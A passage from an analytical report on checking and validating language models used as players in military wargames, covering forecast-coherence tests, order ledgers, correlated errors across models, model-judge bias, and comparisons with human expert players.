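The joint-probability check is clearly the most informative of the three. The negation check is the easiest to run, but on the news questions the forecasters that passed it more often were, if anything, less accurate. A forecaster can pass it by answering 50 per cent to every question.

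Even the high correlations call for caution, because they come from a small group of forecasters and stronger models tend to do better across tasks. Errors on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations may help a staff choose between two models, but they do not show whether a particular forecast from either is right.

### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models in 2026, asking each for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's next daily return falling in a given range. They asked each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in a similar order on both measures (rank correlation 0.91).

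Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. One was that the requester's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Another, among the most damaging, was that the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 per cent. However, the model's contradictions almost disappeared when it was given all 14 questions in one prompt.

A staff testing a model should put each question in a separate session, because a model given all three convoy questions together can make the probabilities multiply correctly even if its estimates about Red are no more accurate. Differences in how researchers ask questions may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models, but it compared the probabilities a model gave to different outcomes of the same event.

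Simple checks may also be too easy for the latest models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven models mostly passed tests in which probabilities had to sum to 1. He concentrated on a harder rule, the law of total probability, which splits a forecast by a cause that nobody can observe directly. For the convoy, the hidden cause might be whether Red's leaders would accept a war:

P(fires) = P(accept war) × P(fires given accept war) + P(do not accept) × P(fires given do not accept)

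If the model answers 0.30, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 to the four questions on the right, those answers combine to (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.70 × 0.10), or 0.31. The model's direct answer was 0.50, and Blue's staff would have to explain the difference.

Potash measures this gap in log-odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where the convoy gap is about 0.8. The average gap was only 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or about two percentage points, compared with 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. Most of GLM 5.3's gaps came from unstable answers, so averaging over wordings would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash had gaps that persisted in every wording, so asking again would not remove them.

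Potash's results apply to individual answers, unlike the comparisons between models. Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Where the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was roughly two to five times that of answers with a gap of 0.1 or less. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be near the truth. The evidence also comes from puzzles with known answers, such as finding a fault in a pump from an inspection log. No comparable record exists of what Red's leaders are thinking. Still, a gap of 0.8 is a good reason to examine the convoy forecast before using it.

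*Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that the probabilities people give a hypothesis and its opposite sum to about 1, but those they give three or more possibilities covering every case usually sum to more than 1. A staff can therefore set a tougher test for an AI or a human Red cell by asking separately how likely Red is to fire, board, block the channel, let the convoy pass or respond in any other way, then checking whether the answers sum to 1.

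### Repairing a contradiction

Adjusting a model's forecasts until they are logically consistent can make them less accurate. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.65 to an attack within 48 hours and 0.55 to an attack within a week. Setting both to 0.60 satisfies the rule that the longer deadline can't have the lower probability. But if the model reached 0.55 by misreading the question about the week, 0.65 was the better forecast and averaging made it worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns against this kind of mechanical adjustment and proposes using the evidence and reasoning that accompany each estimate.

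Experiments support the warning. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its answers by trading them against its answers to related questions. It became more consistent on the rules used for the corrections, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. Earlier, Fluri and colleagues had told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but strong inconsistencies between paraphrased questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. A staff should treat a contradiction as a reason to reread the questions and the evidence, and must base any correction on them.

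The probability that the convoy sails depends on what the staff reports, because Blue may keep the ships in port in response to the forecast. Fluri and colleagues say their method does not suit predictions that influence their own outcomes. Blue can largely avoid this problem by basing its choice on the conditional probability that Red fires if the convoy sails.

### Checking orders against the game

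Orders and rulings can contradict the state of the game, even though they contain no probabilities to compare. A language model may lose track of the game state even when the rules are simple. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the children's dice game Ludo, the share of illegal moves ranged from under 1 per cent for the best models to about 40 per cent for the worst. Military plans must also account for terrain, ammunition and timing, and *IFPV* warns that models may produce conflicting actions, use more resources than are available and order physically impossible manoeuvres.

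A program can catch many of these errors with a ledger, a running record of each unit's position, fuel and weapons and of what each side has seen. These are the main checks, with invented figures:

| Check | Rule | Example of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Force count | Boats ordered ≤ starting boats − losses − boats already committed | Red started with 12 boats, lost 2 and sent 4 south, then orders 8 north when only 6 remain |
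| Ammunition | Shots ordered ≤ shots left | Red orders ten missiles fired from boats carrying eight |
| Travel time | Distance ÷ speed ≤ time available | Boats need three hours to cover 90 nautical miles at 30 knots, but the umpire puts them in place after one |
| Fuel | Distance out + distance back ≤ remaining range | A 280-mile round trip for boats with fuel for 250 miles |
| Rules of engagement | The required permission is on record | A captain fires before Red's capital has released weapons |
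| Knowledge | The target is in that side's own record of sightings | Red attacks a ship in the northern channel at night, where it cannot see |

Some flags mean only that an order needs explaining. Boats can refuel, or their crews may accept a one-way trip. A captain can fire without permission, and the convoy claim deliberately covers that case. The ledger should therefore mark a breach of the rules of engagement without blocking it. Applying some of those rules also requires human judgment. In a scenario from *WARBENCH* (2026), government tanks have 18 main-gun rounds left and rebels hold positions near a hospital courtyard. A program can count the rounds, but a lawyer has to judge whether an attack would do disproportionate harm to civilians.

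The knowledge check is easy to overlook because an order that fails it may still be physically possible. Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, had 15 models play 54 matches of a strategy game with hidden enemy positions. About 58 per cent of their illegal actions came from mistakes about the state of the game or what they could see, such as acting on a hidden square or using a destroyed unit. To check for this in the convoy game, the White cell must record each side's sightings as well as the true map. Red may send boats into the northern channel on a guess. But if it aims missiles at a ship that none of its sensors has detected, either the model invented the target or the software leaked the ship's position.

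A staff could run the ledger in six steps:

1. Before play, the White cell enters the starting forces, their limits and what each side can see.
2. The AI player gives each order in fixed fields: unit, action, target, place and time. If it writes in prose, someone has to translate the order and may introduce errors.
3. The program applies the checks before the umpire rules on the order.
4. A member of the White cell examines each flag and decides whether the order is impossible, forbidden or unusual, or whether the ledger is wrong.
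5. The umpire rules, and the program checks the ruling. In Epstein's test bed, for example, a program could confirm that the umpire compared the die roll with the target number correctly, but it could not show that the target was reasonable.
6. The program updates the forces and sightings, keeping the original order even if the staff corrected it.

The fourth step matters because the rules given to a model may be incomplete. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which presents a set of strategy games for testing models, found that 32 of its 50 rulebooks left out a detail that the game software settled. A model may therefore be flagged for breaking a rule it was never given, in which case the fault is in the briefing.

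Staffs also need a policy for flagged orders. Ricci's game discards them, while *IFPV* lets the planner try again. Retrying makes sense for a plan that Blue intends to carry out, but it can distort a prediction about Red. If the model first orders two sunken boats to attack and then orders a boarding after the program rejects the attack, the rejection has influenced Red's predicted response. The staff should report how often retries occurred and calculate the firing rate with and without those runs.

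### Legal moves in a new game

An AI player could play very badly even if the ledger shows no errors. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, tested this with hexfolk, a strategy game he wrote in November 2026 so that its rules could not have been in any model's training data. Two players each expand from a capital across an island of 121 hexagons, collecting money, buying units and capturing villages. A player wins by taking the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Both players see the whole board, and combat involves no chance.

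Lucca preregistered the test by writing down his questions and expected answers before the games they concerned. He set aside maps for the final games and had each pair of players swap seats on every map. He called one player better only if its Wilson interval lay entirely above the other's. The opponents included a player that chose legal moves at random and a rule player that followed a short list of priorities, such as capturing a city when possible.

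Two small language models first wrote their moves freely. About 98 per cent of these were invalid, and the models won no games against either opponent. Lucca then gave the models a numbered list of legal moves and accepted only a number from it. Invalid moves fell to zero. He expected the models to beat the random player, but they lost to it:

| Player | Wins against random player | Wins against rule player |
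|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal moves only | 10% (4–21%) | 0% (0–7%) |
| Ministral 3B, legal moves only | 2% (0–11%) | 0% (0–7%) |
| Gemini Decision 1 | 80% (67–89%) | 0% (0–7%) |
| Nimble | 100% (93–100%) | 40% (28–54%) |
| Search program without a language model | 100% (98–100%) | 95% (91–97%) |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, based on 50 games per pairing for the models and 200 for the search program. Gemini Decision 1 and Nimble are decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text. They too almost always returned a legal move, but one lost every game to the rule player and the other won 40 per cent.

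The order of the list was a possible explanation, since "end turn" always came last. Lucca shuffled the list for two models running on his own computer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and neither clearly improved. Passivity may have been part of the problem. In the logs, Llama averaged 0.9 actions before ending its turn and Ministral 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the random player. Lucca treats this as a description rather than a tested cause, because Qwen acted about as often as the random player and still did not beat it.

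His budget did not cover frontier models, so the win rates don't show how well a current top model would play. He also tested only one game, which had no hidden information. Despite these limits, his test shows that legal play is not necessarily good play, because the random player never made an illegal move. An AI Red that chose its orders at random from a legal menu would likewise pass most of the ledger's checks.

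Even skilful play would not be enough for the convoy decision, because Blue wants to know what Red's government would do, which may not be the best move. Suppose two models play Red and the consistency checks flag nothing in either one's output. The chance that the convoy sails is 0.40. One model gives a 0.50 chance that Red fires if the convoy sails, and a 0.20 joint probability that the convoy sails and Red fires. The other gives 0.10 and 0.04. Both sets of numbers are coherent, but the first is a reason to postpone the convoy and the second is a reason to escort it.

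## Comparison across models and with separate simulations

When two coherent models disagree about whether Red will fire, an analyst can ask several more and take the majority answer. Agreement among models is evidence only to the extent that they could have made errors independently. Suppose five sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and both answers were equally likely at the start. If their errors are independent and all five answer that Red will fire, the chance that they are right is 0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or about 99 per cent. If the five are copies of one source, the chance is still 70 per cent.

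### Running the comparison

A comparison across models repeats the convoy game with everything except the model held as constant as possible:

1. Choose models from several vendors and families. (A family is a group of models that share a design and much of their training.) Include a large and a small model from one family to see what size alone changes.
2. Give every model the same briefing, order format and number of runs, and never show one model another's answer.
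3. Code all the runs by the same rule and, as before, hide their origin from the coders.
4. Count refusals separately. A model that declines to write an attack order has not predicted that Red will hold fire.
5. Report each model's count before calculating any average.

The second step matters because models that see each other's answers agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) put models in the places of people who had discussed a puzzle. The models reached identical final answers more often than the people had. On a disguised version of the puzzle, they agreed almost totally, but mostly on wrong answers. On the classic version, hiding the other answers made consensus collapse among ordinary chat models but barely affected reasoning models, which probably recognised the solution.

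Suppose the convoy comparison gives these invented results:

| Model | Vendor | Size | Runs in which Red fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Large | 36 of 50 |
| B | First, same family as A | Small | 41 of 50 |
| C | Second | Large | 33 of 50 |
| D | Third | Large | 38 of 50 |
| E | Fourth | Small | 27 of 50 |

Every model's attack rate is far above Blue's threshold of 20 per cent. Pooling the runs would give 175 attacks in 250, with an interval of 64 to 75 per cent, but that interval would wrongly treat the five models' answers as one large independent sample. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested the effect of this mistake in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using ten AI judges that compared pairs of answers. On one set of questions, counting every vote separately gave a statistically significant result in 79 per cent of samples, compared with 52 per cent when they counted each pair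 of answers once.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose *k* models answer many yes-or-no questions and each is wrong with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two models' errors. It is 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions and 0 if one model's errors reveal nothing about the other's. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the share of models that are wrong has a variance of:

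p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With independent models it would be p(1 − p) ÷ *k*. Dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by the actual variance gives the number of independent models whose average would vary just as much:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where it accounts for the tendency of people in the same neighbourhood to give similar answers. With *r* at 0.6, five models count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent models.

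| Models | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The effective number of models cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however many the staff adds. The same limit applies to repeated runs of one model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the runs' shared bias makes ten ratings worth only one or two independent ones.

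The formula assumes that all pairs of models are equally correlated, and it measures how much an average varies, not how often a majority is right. It also misses any error that is constant across questions, because a correlation is calculated after subtracting each model's average error. If all five models overstate every country's readiness to fire by 30 percentage points, *r* could still be zero, so a high effective number would not rule out a bias that every model shares.

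### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest study is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong. On average the two had chosen the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. (This 60 per cent is not an *r* of 0.6 and does not belong in the formula, because it leaves out how often one model errs and the other doesn't.)

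Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models will make different errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

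*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Three later studies measured *r* itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence followed from another, *SynthAVE* (2026) used them to check product labels for online shops, and Hossain and colleagues had them choose the better of two answers.

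| Study | Panel | Average r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models had been equally accurate but made their errors independently, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. The whole panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while its best model was right 71.8 per cent of the time.

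The studies disagree about whether using models from different vendors reduces correlation. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation (*r*) was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a gap of only 0.05, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the strongest models were about as correlated across vendors as within one. A staff that compares the flagship models of three vendors may therefore get little more independent judgment than it would from one model.

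Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. The correlation between a strong model's errors and a small one's was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three flagships alone. The low correlation arose partly because the weak models got questions wrong that were easy for the strong ones.

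Agreement between models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement among independently trained models to select answers, and finds that this can outperform purpose-built checking models. It predicts that success depends on how separate the models' errors are. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that consensus among small models was more informative when they came from a mix of three families. Both papers relied on questions with known answers, which let the researchers check whether the answers the models agreed on were correct.

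### Estimating the correlation without an answer key

To calculate *r*, the staff has to know which answers were errors. Agreement alone can't supply this, because accurate models agree by being right. Goel and colleagues build on a measure that corrects for this:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models agree on 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, independent errors would produce exactly that much agreement (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and the score is 0. If each is right only 60 per cent of the time, independent errors would produce only 52 per cent agreement, and the score is 0.63. For questions about the intentions of Red's leaders, nobody knows whether the models are right 90 per cent of the time or 60.

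One shortcut is to compare the spread of votes with the spread that independent voters would produce. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) did this for five models and found that the variance was about three times what independent voters would produce, making the five models equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent evaluations. But the spread also grows when models correctly agree that some packages are relevant and others are not, so a large spread can be due to shared knowledge as well as shared error.

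A better option is to use proxy questions that resemble the real one but have known answers. For the convoy, these could include short-term forecasts about ships and patrols, outcomes of lesser-known confrontations at sea, and facts about Red's doctrine. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 questions. But the questions that are easiest to mark are the least like the convoy question. If models made the same mistakes about doctrine, that would show that they share gaps in knowledge, but not whether they share a readiness to order attacks.

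Hossain and colleagues warn against applying an estimate from one task to a very different one. They also show that a low correlation can mislead. They altered the answer key so that errors fell mainly where a group of judges shared a preference for answers in a particular position. The correlation of the votes dropped from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority had become less reliable.

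The staff should therefore report a range. If the proxy questions give values of *r* from 0.2 to 0.6, the five convoy models count as 2.8 to 1.5 sources, provided the proxies are representative.

### Models as judges of other models

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to grade another's output. A judge model that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves.

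Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges on the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of this correlation, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

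If model C rates model A's attack order as "realistic", the staff learns little except that C would probably have produced an attack order too. Model judges are safer for narrow tasks, such as coding whether an order includes firing on the frigate, because a person can check a sample of the codes against the orders. They are much less useful for judging whether Red's government would give such an order.

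### Sources of another kind

A source that does not learn from text is more likely to err separately from a language model. Each alternative also answers a different part of the question:

| Source | What it produces | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based combat model | Losses, from force sizes and tables of hit rates | The tables fit these weapons and crews |
| Physics-based simulation | Movement, detection and missile flight | The speeds, sensor ranges and tactics entered are right |
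| Game theory | Each side's best choice, given the other's | Each side's aims and beliefs, and that it pursues them consistently |
| Separate human estimate | A specialist's probability that Red fires | Experience of Red carries over to this blockade |

The first two can test a reason for an order but not the order itself. Suppose several AI players attack because they expect eight missiles to "overwhelm" the frigate. If a simulation gives each missile a 5 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. The reason then looks weak, but Red's leaders may still believe it, and their belief decides whether they fire.

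Game theory can be used to model Red's choice between firing and letting the convoy pass directly. Suppose that keeping the blockade is worth 10 to Red, a war is worth −40, and letting the convoy pass is worth 0. If firing preserves the blockade but leads to war with probability *q*, its expected value to Red is 10 − 40*q*. Red should fire only if its leaders put *q* below 25 per cent. This threshold is only as reliable as the invented values behind it, but anyone can see and change those values, unlike a language model's preferences.

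A human estimate is separate only if the specialists write it down before they see the AI's output. People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli puts human panels at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same questions. But the human figure treats the annotators as interchangeable members of the public, and officers who attended the same staff college may be more alike.

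These sources are not separate if the staff gives them the same wrong data. For example, a wrong missile range in the shared force list will distort both the AI player's output and the simulation's results.

### GenWar Lab

Some organisations now combine a language model and a simulation in one system. Johns Hopkins APL, a Maryland laboratory that does research for the US military, announced its GenWar Lab in October 2025. The lab uses commercial language models. One of its two main tools, GenWar TTX, is for tabletop exercises. AI agents act as advisers and adversary leaders, and people question them and make requests. The tool's lead envisages running hundreds of games in a few days and looking for patterns.

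GenWar Sim adds AFSIM, a simulation framework that the US military uses to model weapons and battles. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes the usual process, in which a human analyst writes down how each platform should behave, codes this into AFSIM and examines the output. The laboratory tested whether a language model could do the analyst's work. The trial scenario had two Blue players and one Red player, each of whom could be a person or a model.

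Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* promises "AI-informed dialogue and physics-based adjudication". For the convoy, those words would cover four separate steps:

| Step | Who or what does it | What supports the result |
|---|---|---|
| Red decides to attack with four boats | A human or AI player | Only evidence about that player; the simulation adds none |
| The system turns the order into simulation inputs | Language model | A comparison of the inputs with the order |
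| The boats move, detect the frigate and fire | AFSIM | The physical models and data, if someone has validated them for this use |
| The system reports what happened | Language model | A comparison of the report with the simulation's log |

Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative Wargaming* calls the adjudication traceable, which is a real advantage in the third step over an AI umpire that picks the result itself. An analyst can trace a missile hit back to the simulation's inputs, but no further than the order to fire. The simulation did not test whether Red would attack, so a precise account of how the frigate sank can make the attack look more probable than it is.

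In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, Kevin Mather, who leads the lab, says that how well the models can replicate an adversary is the "much harder question". He considers it slightly easier to replicate the laboratory's own people playing Red. Success at the easier task would show that a model can replace a Red cell, but the model would also reproduce that cell's mistakes about the adversary. Mather's colleague Kelly Diaz adds that GenWar Sim, which returns results in about a minute, works at a much lower level of detail than studies that take months.

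The US Air Force has also combined AI with conventional adjudication. According to *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026), the service's March 2026 game used physics-based modelling to assess moves, while an AI platform sped up the analysis and recorded decisions and evidence.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) defend this division of labour in general in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They propose that the language model translate questions and explain results, while a model trained on quantitative records does the reasoning. They are not neutral, since all three are affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and the paper describes a system of the kind they recommend. Their argument is convincing for fuel and missile flight, but it helps little with Red's intentions because no quantitative record of those exists.

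### Finding the assumption behind a disagreement

Disagreement between sources is often more useful than agreement because the staff can trace it to an assumption. To do this, the staff has to change one assumption at a time. Otherwise, there will be more than one possible cause and the staff won't be able to tell which is responsible. League and Dawson had this problem when they compared their games with Payne's.

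Suppose Red fires in 70 per cent of the five models' runs, the game-theory model predicts that Red will hold fire, and a specialist on Red's navy puts the chance of an attack at 15 per cent. The staff lists what each source assumes about points such as Red's aim, the frigate's defences and the risk of war. It doesn't average 70 and 15, because the result, about 42 per cent, would match no source's account of Red. The sources differ most on the risk of war. The models' explanations mostly assume that Blue will back down, the game-theory model sets *q* at 40 per cent, and the specialist thinks Red's leaders regard war as about as likely as not.

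The staff then gives the sources the same assumption, in both directions. Lowering *q* to 10 per cent makes firing worth 10 − 4, or 6, so the game-theory model now predicts an attack. Adding to the briefing that Red's leaders see a 40 per cent risk of war changes the invented AI results as follows:

| Model | Fires with the original briefing | Fires with a 40% risk of war stated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
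| B | 41 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| C | 33 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| D | 38 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| E | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The outputs of models A to D had differed from the other sources mainly on the risk of war. Model E's output hardly changes with the new sentence, so either the model doesn't take the sentence into account or its attacks have another cause. The staff can look for another cause by changing the next assumption on the list.

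The staff created the new agreement by supplying the 40 per cent, so it doesn't confirm that Red will hold fire. But Blue's intelligence analysts now have a narrower question to answer: how likely do Red's leaders think it is that firing on the frigate would start a war? If the analysts can't answer it, the staff should give Blue's government both forecasts, each with the assumption it depends on.

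## Comparison with human players

The staff can also have people play Red under the same conditions as the AI player and compare the results. Human games are a partial referent for an AI player. They show how informed people act when they face Red's choices, which is closer to what Blue wants to know than another model's output, but the players are not Red's leaders. The comparison supports a forecast about Red only if the AI player behaves like the human players and the human players behave like Red's government. Most of the research covers only the first condition.

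### Setting up the comparison

For the convoy, the staff would proceed as follows:

1. Give human teams and the AI player the same briefing, forces, options and time limits.
2. Assign versions of the scenario at random, such as with and without a third country's threat to enter the war.
3. Record each human player's background and give the AI player matching personas.
4. Count each team as one observation, because teammates influence each other.
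5. Compare how often the two groups choose each action, then check whether those shares change in the same way with the version and the players' backgrounds.

Suppose 20 human teams and 200 AI runs produce these invented results:

| Red's main response | Human teams | AI runs | AI share minus human share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on the frigate | 6 (30%) | 140 (70%) | +40 points (+17 to +57) |
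| Boards a merchant ship | 3 (15%) | 12 (6%) | −9 points (−30 to +2) |
| Blocks the channel without firing | 8 (40%) | 48 (24%) | −16 points (−38 to +3) |
| Seizes a Blue ship in another sea | 3 (15%) | 0 (0%) | −15 points (−36 to −5) |

The AI player clearly fires more often and seizes less often than the human teams. For boarding and blocking, the intervals include zero, but with only 20 teams this is weak evidence that the AI and the humans agree. The gap for blocking could be as large as 38 points.

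An equivalence test can provide stronger evidence. The staff chooses in advance the largest gap between human and AI results it would tolerate, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) requires model estimates to pass such a test before they are used in place of human responses. But the test needs many human players. If exactly 40 per cent of human teams and 40 per cent of AI runs block the channel, showing that the true gap is under 10 percentage points takes about 65 human teams, even with unlimited AI runs.

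### An experiment with 214 experts

The founding experiment of this kind is Stanford University's *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). It compared 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since superseded.

The game is set in 2026 near the Taiwan Strait, where small boats of China's maritime militia are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group. The players act as deputy cabinet officials advising the US president, who has told them to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order of priority.

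In the first move, the team recommends rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled defence system. In the second move, the team plans a response after the system has fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. This happens whatever the team recommended, so the second move is comparable across teams. Over the two moves, a team can select any of 21 actions, from holding fire at all costs to an invasion.

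The researchers randomly varied three features of the scenario: the defence system's accuracy (70–85 or 95–99 per cent), the crew's training, and whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo. They ran 80 simulated games for each model configuration. In each game, one model wrote a discussion among six players and then stated the team's choices. The simulated players' backgrounds came from the survey answers of the first 107 human participants.

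The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Some of these matches may be differences that the experiment was too small to detect. A simple calculation shows that, with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the gap for an action that half the teams choose has to reach about 18 percentage points to be significant.

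Counting matches also treats every action as equally important. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts in the first move, and an increase in defence production more often in the second. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new system select targets while people decided when to fire. Payne summarises the study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the study's current version is more cautious, stating that the models "can be more aggressive" and finding no clear pattern in the second move.

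The models were closer to the experts in how they responded to changes in the scenario. Only China's behaviour had a significant effect on the experts' choices, and the same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. This is encouraging, but the test is coarse because it shows only whether a change had an effect, not how large the effect was.

When the researchers added the president's priorities to the models' briefing, GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, even though the priorities included an instruction to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not order fire more often, but they chose some of the options for holding fire less often.

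### Simulated discussions and simulated backgrounds

Lamparth and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated discussion, from none to about 1,050 words per move. They measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. With a longer discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive and came closer to the human level, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it. However, all three models also selected more actions in total, which took them further from the experts. Adjusting the discussion length to match human aggressiveness would therefore have made the number of actions match less well.

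The simulated players' discussions were poor. Each player typically spoke once and hardly ever disagreed with the others, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the players to argue more did not help. The discussions were better with GPT-4 and GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the researchers expect more capable models to improve them further.

The models' insensitivity to players' backgrounds is the most damaging result for wargaming. Changing the players' age, gender or profession made no significant difference to any action. The researchers then described everyone on a team as either a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and still found no significant difference in either move. Staffs choose human players for their experience and temperament. If personas don't affect the moves, running the convoy game with 20 different Red admirals adds no more variety than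 running it 20 times with the same one.

The experiment is also of limited use for predicting an adversary. The experts played American officials, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample leaned towards the American perspective. The experiment therefore compared the models with people playing roles close to their own, and a good match would not have shown that a model can play China, or Red.

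### A comparison with newer models

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Their human players were graduate students at American universities rather than experts. The four simulations covered the Middle East, the Arctic, US-China tensions over Taiwan, and a US wildfire. In each round, a group of students representing a state or organisation made one economic, one security and one political choice from short menus. The models received the same reading material and options.

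In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time, with Gemini and Claude matching them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would agree with the students roughly 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The second-round results are therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

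Part of the fall may come from the design, because the students discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas under the published prompt the model gives its choices for both rounds in a single answer. The researchers instead suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a situation becomes more complex.

The study also doesn't measure how often people agree with one another. It reports 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, which implies only one student group for each role. A model that agreed with a group 54 per cent of the time would be as good a substitute as another group if two groups playing the same role agreed half the time, but a poor one if they agreed 90 per cent of the time.

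Two other findings matter when an AI plays Red. Agreement was highest for the wildfire and lowest for the Arctic, where the actors were rival states. Stability and de-escalation were the main argument in roughly a third of the models' explanations, and openly adversarial reasoning was rare. Explanations are weak evidence of what produced a choice, and the chosen actions became more severe between rounds for both students and models. Still, the researchers conclude that the models may fail to represent governments that think mainly in terms of power.

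### Why matching the average is not enough

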